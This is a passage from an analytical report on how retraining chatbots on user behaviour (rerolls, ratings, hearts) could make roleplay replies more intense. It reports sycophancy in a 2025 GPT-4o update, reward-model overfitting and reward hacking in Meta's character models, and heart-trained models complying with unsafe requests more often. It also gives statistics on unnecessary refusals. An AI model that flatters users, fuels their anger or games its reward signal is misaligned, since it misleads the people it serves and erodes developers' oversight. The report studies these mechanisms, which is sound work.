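The most specific claim comes from a second-hand source, *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025), which summarises a company blog post about Kaiju, the family of language models that Character.AI built for its app. Before release, the company fine-tuned the models and then trained them with reinforcement learning based on user feedback, which could have been star ratings, rerolls or written comments. The summary lists this training as part of a safety and alignment process.

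*Character.AI*, a set of third-party notes from March 2026, reports instead that the company told users a star rating mainly affects the character they are rating, with some effect on how replies are selected in general, and that feedback doesn't change the underlying model. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they describe different periods or kinds of feedback, and neither mentions rerolls. The notes aren't a dependable guide to the company's training methods, and they leave open whether it saved ratings for later use.

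There seems to be no public evidence on whether Talkie, another app for chatting with characters, uses rerolls as labels. Meta's approach is better documented, but it relied on thumbs up and continued conversations.

Many companies' terms of service reserve the right to train on chats, but this doesn't show that any of them uses rerolls as training labels. A company might use chats only to teach a model how dialogue works, or count rerolls only to find out which of two models people prefer.

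Rerolls can influence a model even if no one trained it on reroll labels. If a company saves only the replies users kept and fine-tunes a model on those chats, the training text reflects users' choices. Someone who discarded nine tame replies and kept an explicit one has contributed one explicit example and no tame ones. The company could truthfully say that it doesn't use rerolls as labels, even though they affected its model.

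Old logs may also outlast the company that collected them. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that a $10 million bid for Character.AI covered the app and users' chat histories, and depended on transferring those histories without asking users again. A buyer could fine-tune a model on the kept replies. To derive pairwise labels, it would also need the replies users discarded, and there is no public information on whether Character.AI stored them.

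## How selection compounds over rounds of training

A company that fine-tunes a model on the replies users kept can repeat the process. It releases the new model, users keep some of its replies, and the company trains the next version on those. These rounds can be quick. Nie and colleagues produced Meta's 15 versions in about 20 months, though they relied mainly on annotators' judgements.

### Deriving the selection gradient

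Sort the replies a model could give in some situation into types. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the replies and has intensity zᵢ, and users keep it with probability wᵢ. Write w̄ for the overall keep rate, which is the average of wᵢ across all replies. Among the replies that users keep, type i then has the share

qᵢ′ = qᵢ × wᵢ / w̄.

If the company trains the model until its output matches the kept replies, qᵢ′ is also the new probability of type i. Replies that users keep more often than average become more common, and the others become rarer. Subtracting the old mean intensity from the new one gives

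Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1)zᵢ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here Δz̄ is the change in mean intensity after one round. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between being kept and intensity, which equals the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if users keep intense replies more often than mild ones, negative if less often, and zero if intensity makes no difference. Dividing by w̄ scales the covariance by the average keep rate, so a ten-point advantage in keep rate matters more when users keep 20% of replies than when they keep 80%.

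This is one part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the full version:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄.

The added term covers any difference between parents and offspring, which for a language model are the replies users kept and the replies the model writes after training on them. The term would be negative if the company's safety training toned down what the model had learned, and positive if the model exaggerated it. Leaving the term out means assuming there is no transmission bias.

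The extra term also means that a trend can have causes other than selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* gives the example of songs that become simpler with each generation of singers. People may have selected the simpler songs, but singers may also have simplified the songs as they learned them. Similarly, if each version of a roleplay model is more explicit than the last, users' choices are only one possible cause. The developer may have added more erotic fiction to the training data.

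### A small advantage over ten rounds

In this invented example, 5% of a model's replies are explicit. Users keep 90% of the explicit replies and 60% of the others, so the overall keep rate is 61.5%. The covariance between a reply being explicit and being kept is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.014. Dividing it by 0.615 gives an increase of 2.3 percentage points, so 7.3% of the new model's replies are explicit.

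Several rounds are easier to follow using odds, the ratio of explicit replies to all others. If users keep 90% of the explicit replies and 60% of the others, each round multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5. If those rates were swapped, each round would multiply the odds by two thirds.

| Rounds of training | Users keep explicit replies more often | Users keep explicit replies less often |
|---|---|---|
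| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 75% | 0.1% |

The first round raises the share by 2.3 points, but a round raises it by about ten when the share is close to half, because selection has the largest effect when both kinds of reply are common. A developer who checked only the first update might therefore see little cause for concern.

Only the ratio of the keep rates affects the result, so keep rates of 30% and 20% would give the same table. Smaller ratios take much longer. Explicit replies become the majority in the eighth round at a ratio of 1.5, and in the 31st at 1.1. The example also assumes more rerolling than Chai reported, which was about 20% of replies. If Chai's users kept every explicit reply and 80% of the rest, the ratio would be 1.25, and explicit replies would reach 33% of the total after ten rounds.

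Frank points out that the Price equation alone can't predict change over several rounds, because it doesn't specify how the keep rates will change. The table assumes they stay constant. If users keep explicit replies partly because those replies are rare, their advantage over other replies will shrink as they become common.

### What the example depends on

Selection makes replies more intense in a given context only if users keep the more intense replies more often in that context. Suppose users keep explicit replies in erotic scenes and discard them in detective stories. A model that takes the conversation into account can learn both patterns. Its erotic scenes would become more explicit and its detective stories less so, and the average across all chats might hardly change.

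Selection alone can make intense replies more common only if the model already produces some, because it multiplies existing probabilities and a probability of zero stays at zero. In actual training, a model that learns from mildly explicit replies may also become more likely to write stronger ones that it almost never produced before.

Finally, for selection to compound, each round needs new replies from the updated model. A developer who trains the original model on the same log a second time gets 7.3% again. Nie and colleagues repeated their rejection sampling on users' latest conversations with every update, which avoided relying on old data. They meant this to improve quality, but it would also let any bias in the selection build up from one version to the next.

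### What slows the process down

One way to limit this compounding is to mix in fixed data that users' choices don't affect, such as the original training examples. Let a be the share of the training data that is fixed. The new model's probability of giving a reply is then a times that reply's share of the fixed data, plus (1 − a) times its share of the kept replies. The table continues the example with keep rates of 90% and 60%, and gives the share at which explicit replies would eventually settle.

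| Fixed share of training data | If 5% of the fixed data is explicit | If none of it is explicit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 72% | 70% |
| 20% | 45% | 40% |
| 50% | 9% | 0% |

Mixing a little fixed data into each round slows the growth of explicit replies but doesn't stop it, even if that data contains nothing explicit. While explicit replies are rare, selection multiplies their share by about 1.5 per round, and mixing multiplies it by 1 − a, where a is the fixed data's fraction of the training set. The share therefore keeps growing if a is below about one third.

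A developer can also directly control the mix of selected data. Nie and colleagues capped each character at 3% of the conversations and adjusted the sample to match either real traffic or preset targets. They also removed pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour these superficial features. They don't list intensity among the features they balanced. If a developer held explicit replies at 5% of the training examples in every round, users' choices could no longer raise that share, but could still affect which explicit replies the model learned from.

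Another brake is a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In this kind of training, the best trade-off between the reward r and the penalty has a known form, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give as

new probability of a reply ∝ reference probability × e^(r/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If explicit replies score 0.4 higher than others and β is 1, their odds rise by a factor of about 1.5. Halving β squares the factor, to about 2.25.

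The choice of reference model matters as much as β. If the reference is always the original model and the rewards don't change, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 once and stay there. If the developer replaces the reference with the latest version after each round, the odds rise by that factor every time, because the penalty limits the change in each round but not the total change.

Showing users fewer candidates also slows selection. Suppose users pick the explicit reply in 60% of pairs that contain one explicit and one mild reply, and the company trains only on their picks. With two candidates per message, the share of explicit replies rises from 5% to 6% after one round and to 25% after ten. With a very large number of candidates and the same preference, it rises to 7.3% after one round and 75% after ten. At the start, both candidates in a pair are mild about 90% of the time, so most users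 have no explicit reply to pick.

### Reranking once and retraining repeatedly

Best-of-N, which Chai used with N = 4 and later N = 16, also selects among candidates but leaves the language model unchanged. This puts a ceiling on how far the replies that users see can move from the model's ordinary output. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each reply, take the logarithm of how many times likelier best-of-N makes it, then average over the replies that best-of-N returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The ceiling is

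KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. In their simplest counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. The best answer can't become more than twice as likely however large N is, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact when a model almost never produces the same reply twice in a batch, which is probably true for most roleplay replies longer than a few words.

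A low divergence doesn't guarantee that a rare kind of reply stays rare. In the earlier example of a reward model that scored only intensity, best-of-4 raised the share of intense replies from 5% to 19%. But the share would stay at 19% as long as the app used the same language model, reward model and N.

Retraining removes this ceiling. In *best-of-N distillation*, the developer trains the model to produce in one attempt what best-of-N would have selected. In the Google DeepMind paper *BOND* (2024), Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues developed a version of this to avoid generating N candidates for every reply. They note that taking the best of N from a model that already matches best-of-N is equivalent to taking the best of N² from the original. After M rounds, the result is equivalent to best-of-N^M.

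With N = 4, two rounds are equivalent to choosing among 16 of the original model's replies, and three rounds to choosing among 64. If the reward model scored only intensity, the share of explicit replies would rise from 5% to 19% after one round, 56% after two, and 96% after three. The upper bound on the divergence from the original model would rise from 0.64 nats after one round to 3.17 after three. These figures assume perfect imitation and an extreme reward model, so a real system would move more slowly. Even so, two companies with the same reward model and the same N could get very different results if only one of them retrains.

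*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a single round of distillation produces a model only as good as best-of-N of the original. A company could also distill once from best-of-4 outputs and continue to use best-of-4 in the app, so that its users would see the equivalent of best-of-16.

Sessa and colleagues recommend many small steps, for example with N = 2, partly because a very large N eventually selects replies that the reward model scores too highly. Small steps make training more stable, but ten rounds at N = 2 are still equivalent to choosing among 1,024 candidates. If the reward model gives intense replies scores that are too high, the error can still compound.

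### The theory of retraining on users' picks

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when models train on outputs that users picked, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example was Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users choose one to enlarge, and a public dataset of enlarged pictures can end up in the training data of later models.

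Ferbach and colleagues model a generator that produces K outputs independently and a user who picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The developer trains the next generator on the picks, and the cycle repeats. They assume that all users share one fixed reward function, that the reward has an upper limit r*, and that each new generator reproduces the distribution of picks perfectly.

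Under these assumptions, they prove that the average of e^r increases each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r*).

This guaranteed improvement is larger when the outputs differ more in reward. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches its maximum and the variance in reward falls to zero. If the original generator has some chance of producing outputs with the top reward, the final generator produces only those, in the same relative proportions as at the start. With a very large K, t rounds of retraining on picks have the same effect as optimising the reward once with a penalty of β = 1/t, so the penalty for ten rounds is one tenth as strong as for one.

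The variance in this result is a special case of the covariance derived above, because the trait that changes here is the reward itself, and the covariance of reward with itself is its variance. The theorem therefore guarantees that reward rises, but not that intensity does. If the replies users like best are slow, affectionate and only mildly sexual, repeated selection will converge on those. It will converge on the most extreme replies only if users prefer them to everything else the model can produce.

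Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs, with an image classifier in place of users. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the class shares became steadily more unequal. Roleplay outputs could likewise become more intense even if the ratings weren't meant to reward intensity.

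### How much real data it takes

When two thirds of each training set consisted of real pictures, the ten classes in the second test stayed roughly equal while the average reward still rose. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the generator stays within a fixed distance of the real data if users' picks make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates (less than a quarter for four candidates).

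Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) found in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that the process reaches the same end point from any start if the fixed share of the data exceeds the same threshold, 1 − 1/K. A small change in users' preferences then moves that end point only slightly. Without fixed data, the process still converges, but a tiny change in preferences can completely change the result. For example, if explicit and romantic replies are almost equally popular, a minor shift could determine which one eventually takes over.

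The threshold is a worst-case guarantee. In the example with keep rates of 90% and 60%, fixing half the data was enough to hold explicit replies at 9%, because the preference was moderate. What the fixed data contains also matters. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to keep four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes above 8% each while selection favoured airplanes. An equal mix of all ten classes failed for all four even when it made up half the training data, while a mix designed to protect those four succeeded with a third.

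### When preferences differ or change

In the 2024 theory, every user has the same taste. Zhao and colleagues add random variation to users' choices and find that the process still converges. But in most of their analysis the variation has the same distribution for every output, so it represents unpredictable users better than it represents two groups that want opposite things.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) add a second group of users by imagining a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform. The effect depends on the covariance between the two groups' exponentiated rewards (e^r). If the covariance is positive, the ordinary users' average reward continues to rise. If it is negative, their average reward may rise, fall or fluctuate, and adding real data doesn't guarantee that it stays above its starting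 level. The same mathematics applies to groups that rate honestly but have opposed tastes.

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models repeated selection by both a model's owner and the public. In each round, the owner selects outputs first, and the public selects from those the owner kept. If some outputs are favourites of both, only those survive. Otherwise, the owner's favourites survive, and the public's preferences decide among them. If a roleplay company accepts all replies within its rules equally and its users prefer the most intense reply they can get, the theory implies that the model will drift toward the most intense replies the rules allow.

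Preferences may also adapt to what the model produces. Wei and colleagues simulated users who gradually come to like what they see most often. Without real data in training, users who initially preferred airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who initially preferred cats shifted the model toward cats. When 90% of the data was real, both runs stayed close to an equal mix. The simulation assumed that preferences drift, so it isn't evidence that roleplay users' tastes change. The drift also made little difference to whether one class took over, because selection was strong enough without it.

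None of these experiments involved roleplay, and most used pictures. They support the general mechanism but don't show how strong it is in a companion app. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies several models that train on one another's outputs and finds that stronger selection by users doesn't always bring a model closer to their preferences. This could matter for small roleplay developers who fine-tune on text from other companies' models.

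The other complication arises when a developer also retrains the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that a language model can learn to produce poor replies that the reward model overrates, and that feedback on those replies can reinforce the reward model's errors. They reduced the problem in a small Llama model by penalizing its influence on the next reward model. Without such a correction, a reward model that slightly overrates intense replies could become more biased each round, even if users' preferences stayed the same.

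## What happened to outputs when chatbots were optimised on user behaviour

If the feedback signal causes escalation, optimising the same chatbot for a different signal should change its replies, even with the same users. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using BlenderBot, an experimental chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. BlenderBot, with about 3 billion parameters, is now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment compares signals more cleanly than the later accounts from Meta and OpenAI do.

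### One set of conversations, several signals

Pang and colleagues derived several labels from 3.1 million BlenderBot messages and users' replies to them. One label counted a BlenderBot message as good if the user replied at all. Another required a reply of at least 20 words. Others required a reply of at least five words that existing sentiment and emotion classifiers judged positive or joyful.

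The researchers trained a separate classifier to predict each label. BlenderBot generated 20 candidate replies for each conversation, and the one the classifier scored highest was used. This is best-of-N with N = 20, so BlenderBot was not changed. GPT-3.5 checked 200 replies per signal for controversial or unfriendly content, and its judgements matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The last column gives the percentage of these comparisons that the selected reply won, minus the percentage it lost.

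| What the classifier predicted | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information | Lead in human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | 17% | 9% | 32.5% | – |
| User replies | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% | −1 |
| User replies with 20 or more words | 17% | 12.5% | 46% | +12 |
| User's reply is positive, 5 or more words | 9.5% | 6% | 41% | +6.5 |
| User's reply is joyful, 5 or more words | 8.5% | 6% | 49% | +9.5 |

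Selecting BlenderBot's messages for whether they would get any reply made them more controversial and unfriendly, and people did not like the bot any better. Pang and colleagues suspect that the selected messages provoked users into answering. Any reply counts as a success under this measure, including an angry reply to an insult.

With only 200 replies per signal, some of these differences could be chance. The rise from 17% to 24.5%, or from 34 controversial replies to 49, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rise in unfriendly replies, from 18 to 25, is further from significance. But the gap between the two signals, 49 controversial replies against 17, is far too large to be chance. The choice of signal clearly mattered, but it is less certain that selecting for replies was worse than not selecting at all.

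Pang and colleagues conclude that signals based on conversation length tend to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. The table supports this only in part, because selecting for long answers left the share of controversial messages at 17% and gave the largest lead in human preference.

Selection also had little room to raise the "user replies" score. The classifier gave BlenderBot's ordinary messages an average of 0.957 out of 1, meaning it already predicted a reply to almost all of them, and gave the selected messages 0.999. When candidates are almost equally likely to get a reply, small quirks in the classifier can decide which one is selected, and the content can change a lot for almost no gain in replies.

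The researchers also tried to predict how many more messages a user would send, a target close to the continuation label used at Chai. Their classifiers never reached 60% accuracy, so they dropped the idea.

It is unclear how far these results apply to roleplay. GPT-3.5 only judged whether a message contained anything controversial, which could include a political opinion, so its labels are weak evidence about sex or violence. Selecting for joy made BlenderBot more polite, but in a companion app it could favour more intense replies, because users may well respond with delight both to the first kiss in a slow romance and to an explicit scene they wanted.

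### How Meta tested its characters

Meta's AI characters are much closer to the apps this report covers. Nie and colleagues released eight versions to the public and tested each in a seven-day experiment, typically giving the new version to 10% of traffic and comparing it with another 10% that kept the old one. They measured the breadth of engagement, which is the average share of the test period in which users engaged with the characters at all. They also measured its depth, which is the amount of activity, such as sending messages, among users who did engage.

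Six of the eight versions raised both depth and breadth. The largest gains were 19.4% in depth, for version 13, and 8.8% in breadth, for version 14. Some of the growth came from new features, since letting characters send pictures raised breadth by itself.

Meta optimised for engagement in these experiments, but most of the reward behind the gains came from annotators' judgements, with less from users' clicks. The team experimented with five signals from users (continuing the conversation, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback), but not with rerolls.

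### When the reward model scores the genre

Nie and colleagues found four biases in the user signals. Users often gave a thumbs up to an answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so a model trained on thumbs favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when people thank each other and say good night, which rewarded flattery. Reward models gave too much weight to whether the user had seemed happy in earlier turns. The ratio of positive to negative labels also varied between uses of the app.

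The last bias matters most for escalation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of ratings in romantic roleplay are positive, compared with 50% in image generation. Nie and colleagues don't publish the actual ratios or say which use had the higher one. A reward model could predict ratings fairly well by scoring every reply in a romance 0.8 and every reply about an image 0.5, whatever the reply contained.

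This shortcut is harmless if the app is choosing among equally romantic replies to the same message, because they all get the same bonus. But suppose the user writes "I sit down next to her" in a story that could become romantic or stay platonic, and one candidate reply is flirtatious while another is friendly. The flirtatious reply looks more like the better-rated genre, so it may score higher even if users in this situation have no preference.

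The shortcut can also change which conversations end up in the training data. In Meta's version of rejection sampling, the best candidate for a message becomes a training example only if its score passes a fixed threshold. If 20% of conversations are romantic, and 60% of those pass compared with 30% of the others, romantic conversations make up 33% of the training examples. This can happen without anyone choosing a more romantic reply over a less romantic one. If romantic conversations passed less often than the others, their share would shrink.

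To address this, Meta used the signals only to rank candidate training examples and kept them out of reinforcement learning, where the model would have had thousands of chances to exploit them. The developers also balanced the sample of conversations by what users were trying to do, but according to the paper they did this before applying the threshold, which could undo some of the balancing. The cap of 3% per character stops one very popular boyfriend character from dominating the data, but many less popular ones could still dominate it together.

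Romance also became overrepresented through a reward model trained on annotators' judgements. For reinforcement learning, the team wanted prompts that the current model handled badly, and at first chose those whose candidate responses had the lowest average score. But long conversations got lower scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty. As a result, the share of roleplay and romantic prompts in the selection was four times their share of traffic.

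The solution was to choose prompts whose candidate replies received widely differing scores. A long conversation lowers the scores of all its candidates together, so it has little effect on the spread. The original rule would have given the model far more training on romance, but what it learned would still have depended on which romantic replies scored well. Over-representing romance increases the effect of any bias toward intense replies but does not create that bias.

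A habit that training rewards in one setting can also appear in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins too often. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the company retired a "Nerdy" personality, but rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. OpenAI removed a reward signal that favoured such creatures, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. A model rewarded for lurid detail in erotic stories might likewise add it to detective stories. Nie and colleagues don't report whether this happened with romance.

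### Version 12

Before each release, Nie and colleagues gave the old and new versions the same prompts and calculated the new version's win rate, which is how often a reward model scored its reply higher. A win rate of 50% means no change. They did this separately for public traffic and internal traffic, which came from staff and contractors testing the characters.

| Version | Win rate, public traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
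|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Version 12 had the best score of any version on public traffic, yet its users chatted slightly less than before. The fall in depth is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%, but an improvement is unlikely. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the model toward kinds of replies that were rare in the reward model's training data and that the reward model scored unreliably.

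Nie and colleagues responded by recommending that win rates stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The paper reports that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, but its figures put version 14 at 68.1%. That version did very well with users, as did version 11, at 66.5%, so a high win rate alone doesn't predict failure. The gap between the two kinds of traffic looks more informative. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Nie and colleagues also treat a large gap as a warning sign, but a single failure isn't enough to show how large a gap is dangerous.

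It isn't clear how much users' clicks contributed to version 12's failure. The paper cites the failure as a reason for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify whether those signals were part of that version's reward. It also gives little detail about the replies. It mentions an excess of emoji, but its figures show emoji in 16.7% of version 12's replies, down from 20.2% for version 10.

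The paper doesn't record whether version 12 was more romantic or more dramatic than version 11. But the episode does show that a reward model's errors can push a companion chatbot toward replies its users don't especially want. Replies could therefore become more extreme without any user demand if the reward model overrated intense ones, and the developer might notice only after release.

Like a penalty measured against the latest version, the ceiling limits each step but not the total distance over many versions.

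### Emoji that the reward model never saw

A model can pick up a bad habit in training without the reward model rewarding it, though developers often assume otherwise. Nie and colleagues tested this by removing all emoji from replies before scoring them, so that the reward model couldn't favour a reply for containing one. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

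They attribute this to the training prompts, which were partial conversations. Many were already full of emoji, and the model imitated the style of earlier turns. They now clean up the prompts as well as the reward model's inputs. They also track how high-scoring and low-scoring replies differ in features such as length, formatting and stock phrases, to see whether a superficial habit is starting to earn reward.

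The experiment is suggestive, but history may not fully explain the result. Deleting the emoji from a gushing reply leaves the gushing words, which the reward model could still have favoured. If it favoured cheerful replies, and those tended to contain emoji, training would have increased both cheerfulness and emoji use. A second run with emoji also removed from the prompts would have separated these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

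Either explanation suggests that hiding explicit words from the reward model would not reliably prevent escalation. The rest of an explicit reply would still differ from a tame one, in its pace or its attention to bodies, and the chatbot could still imitate earlier turns.

Rerolls may also affect training indirectly, through the conversation history. When Meta uses a partial conversation from recent traffic as a training prompt, the earlier turns contain the replies the user kept. If users kept the more heated replies, the prompt would be more heated than the model's ordinary output. Nie and colleagues found that prompts from recent conversations produced 10.6% more depth than prompts from older versions. They didn't measure whether the recent conversations were more intense, and safety filtering would have removed the most explicit ones.

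### Thumbs up at OpenAI

Nie and colleagues compare the bias toward end-of-conversation flattery with a problem OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on April 25 that year and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A chatbot that makes an angry person angrier raises the emotional intensity of the conversation.

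The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

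Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with current and former employees. When OpenAI tested candidate versions on a sample of users, people preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off and too eager to keep the conversation going, but the company released it anyway. Staff who investigated afterwards concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

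OpenAI went back to a version from March, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also too sycophantic. OpenAI describes the thumbs-based reward as new in April, so the reward can't explain the sycophancy in March, though it may have made the problem worse in April.

The company's live experiment measured whether people liked the model and returned to it, and the update improved on those measures, but the company had no test for sycophancy. A roleplay company that measures only conversation length and retention could likewise miss a rise in explicit or violent replies, particularly if users enjoy them.

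### Hearts on Meta's assistant

An experiment by a different team at Meta isolates the effect of a user signal much better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked on Meta AI, a general assistant whose users can put a heart on a reply. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

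In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the share of replies that received a heart rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger. Hearts are rare, so the 28% rise is an increase from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger, and in some chats the model said it on every turn. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave one as they finish a conversation. If these rates also held in the live test, the larger weight produced more than 70 additional goodbyes for each additional heart.

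The heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. When Pang and colleagues selected BlenderBot's messages for getting replies, it asked for information more often, in 47.5% of its messages instead of 32.5%. Both signals come from ordinary users and seem to measure satisfaction, but selecting for replies rewards keeping the conversation going, while selecting for hearts rewards ending it pleasantly.

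Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. This suggests that users in these conversations respond especially well to warmth, and that a roleplay app trained on hearts might change more than a general assistant did. But Han and colleagues don't report whether the role-playing itself became more romantic.

### Rerolls on Talkie

None of the experiments above used rerolls, but MiniMax, the developer of Talkie, has described training on them. In its account of a roleplay model called M2-her, the company lists regeneration patterns and time spent among the signals it learns from. It filters these signals, trains on them, releases the new model and repeats the process.

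MiniMax also reports that rerolls cluster at turning points in a story, such as a declaration of love, where users try several versions to get the moment they want. It interprets this as a search for precision, so a reroll doesn't necessarily mean the first reply was bad. If a developer treats each reroll as a label, emotional high points will make up a much larger share of the data than of the story. A reward model trained on that data would learn users' tastes mostly from scenes such as confessions and farewells, and relatively little from everyday scenes.

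MiniMax hasn't published data comparing the intensity of the replies users kept and discarded, so it is unclear whether they tend to keep more passionate replies or calmer ones.

The company says its main worry in training is a loss of variety, and it stops training early when the replies become too similar. It also reports that overfitting often begins by the second pass through the data. The loss of variety fits the theoretical result that repeated selection on a fixed preference gradually removes the differences between outputs, but it doesn't show what the replies converge on.

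### Whether the replies became more sexual

None of these studies reports how often replies were sexual or violent before and after training on user behaviour. The nearest published figure is Han and colleagues' safety violation rate on prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. It was 11.4% for the version trained without hearts, 12.8% with the smaller weight on hearts and 12.7% with the larger.

The team gives a plausible reason for the increase. People rarely heart a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model learned to score refusals low. Removing such examples from its training data helped only slightly, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. In an app that forbids explicit content, the same bias would favour candidate replies that comply with requests for it. This would happen even if no user preferred explicit replies in general, as long as the people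 who asked for one disliked being refused.

The increase is weak evidence. Tripling the weight on hearts didn't raise the violation rate further, and the paper gives neither a margin of error nor the number of prompts. The rate also combines all kinds of unsafe answers, so sexual ones might have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Still, the figures are less reassuring than the introduction's claim that the method maintained safety, and the paper reports a trade-off between hearts and safety.

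Even an increase in sexual replies from Meta's characters would be hard to interpret. Safety classifiers check characters when users create them, screen messages and replies during chats, and remove unsafe conversations before training, so the model's tendencies could change considerably with little effect on what users see.

Unnecessary refusals on public traffic fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15, according to the full results, although the main text gives much lower figures. Some of the refusals that disappeared may have been in romantic scenes, but Nie and colleagues don't break refusals down by type of scene.

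The signal explanation is therefore well supported for tone. Changing the signal made chatbots more quarrelsome, more cheerful or more inclined to leave, and only the BlenderBot experiment involved no retraining. Applying the explanation to sexual content also requires assuming that explicit replies earn more of whatever the app rewards and that safety training doesn't cancel the effect. Meta could test both assumptions with the curated prompts it already used to score successive versions for emoji, preachiness and false refusals. It could run them with the app's filters turned off and use a classifier to score the replies for sexual content.

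## Whether a minority of users can set the direction

If seekers cause escalation, a small group must be able to change the replies that everyone else gets. How easily it could do so depends on its size and its share of the training data. There is some evidence on both, but it is better for sexual content than for violence.

### How common explicit use is

The best-known figures come from AI Dungeon. In April 2021 an engineer found a security flaw that exposed players' private stories, then downloaded the adventures created over four days. According to the *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021), 31.4% of about 188,000 adventures were sexually explicit and 46.3% were not safe for work, a broader category that includes the explicit ones. *2021 API Vulnerability*, a help page from the game's developer, Latitude, confirms that someone accessed its systems on those dates. Wired's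 *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that Latitude declined to share its own figures with the press.

The engineer searched only the text that players had typed, not the AI's replies or the opening prompts, so the method misses sexual scenes that the AI introduced and the player ignored. A single word with no innocent use marked a whole adventure as explicit. The engineer called the percentages lower bounds because the word list was incomplete, but the one-word rule could also inflate them, since players typed about 21 actions per adventure and one crude joke among them would count.

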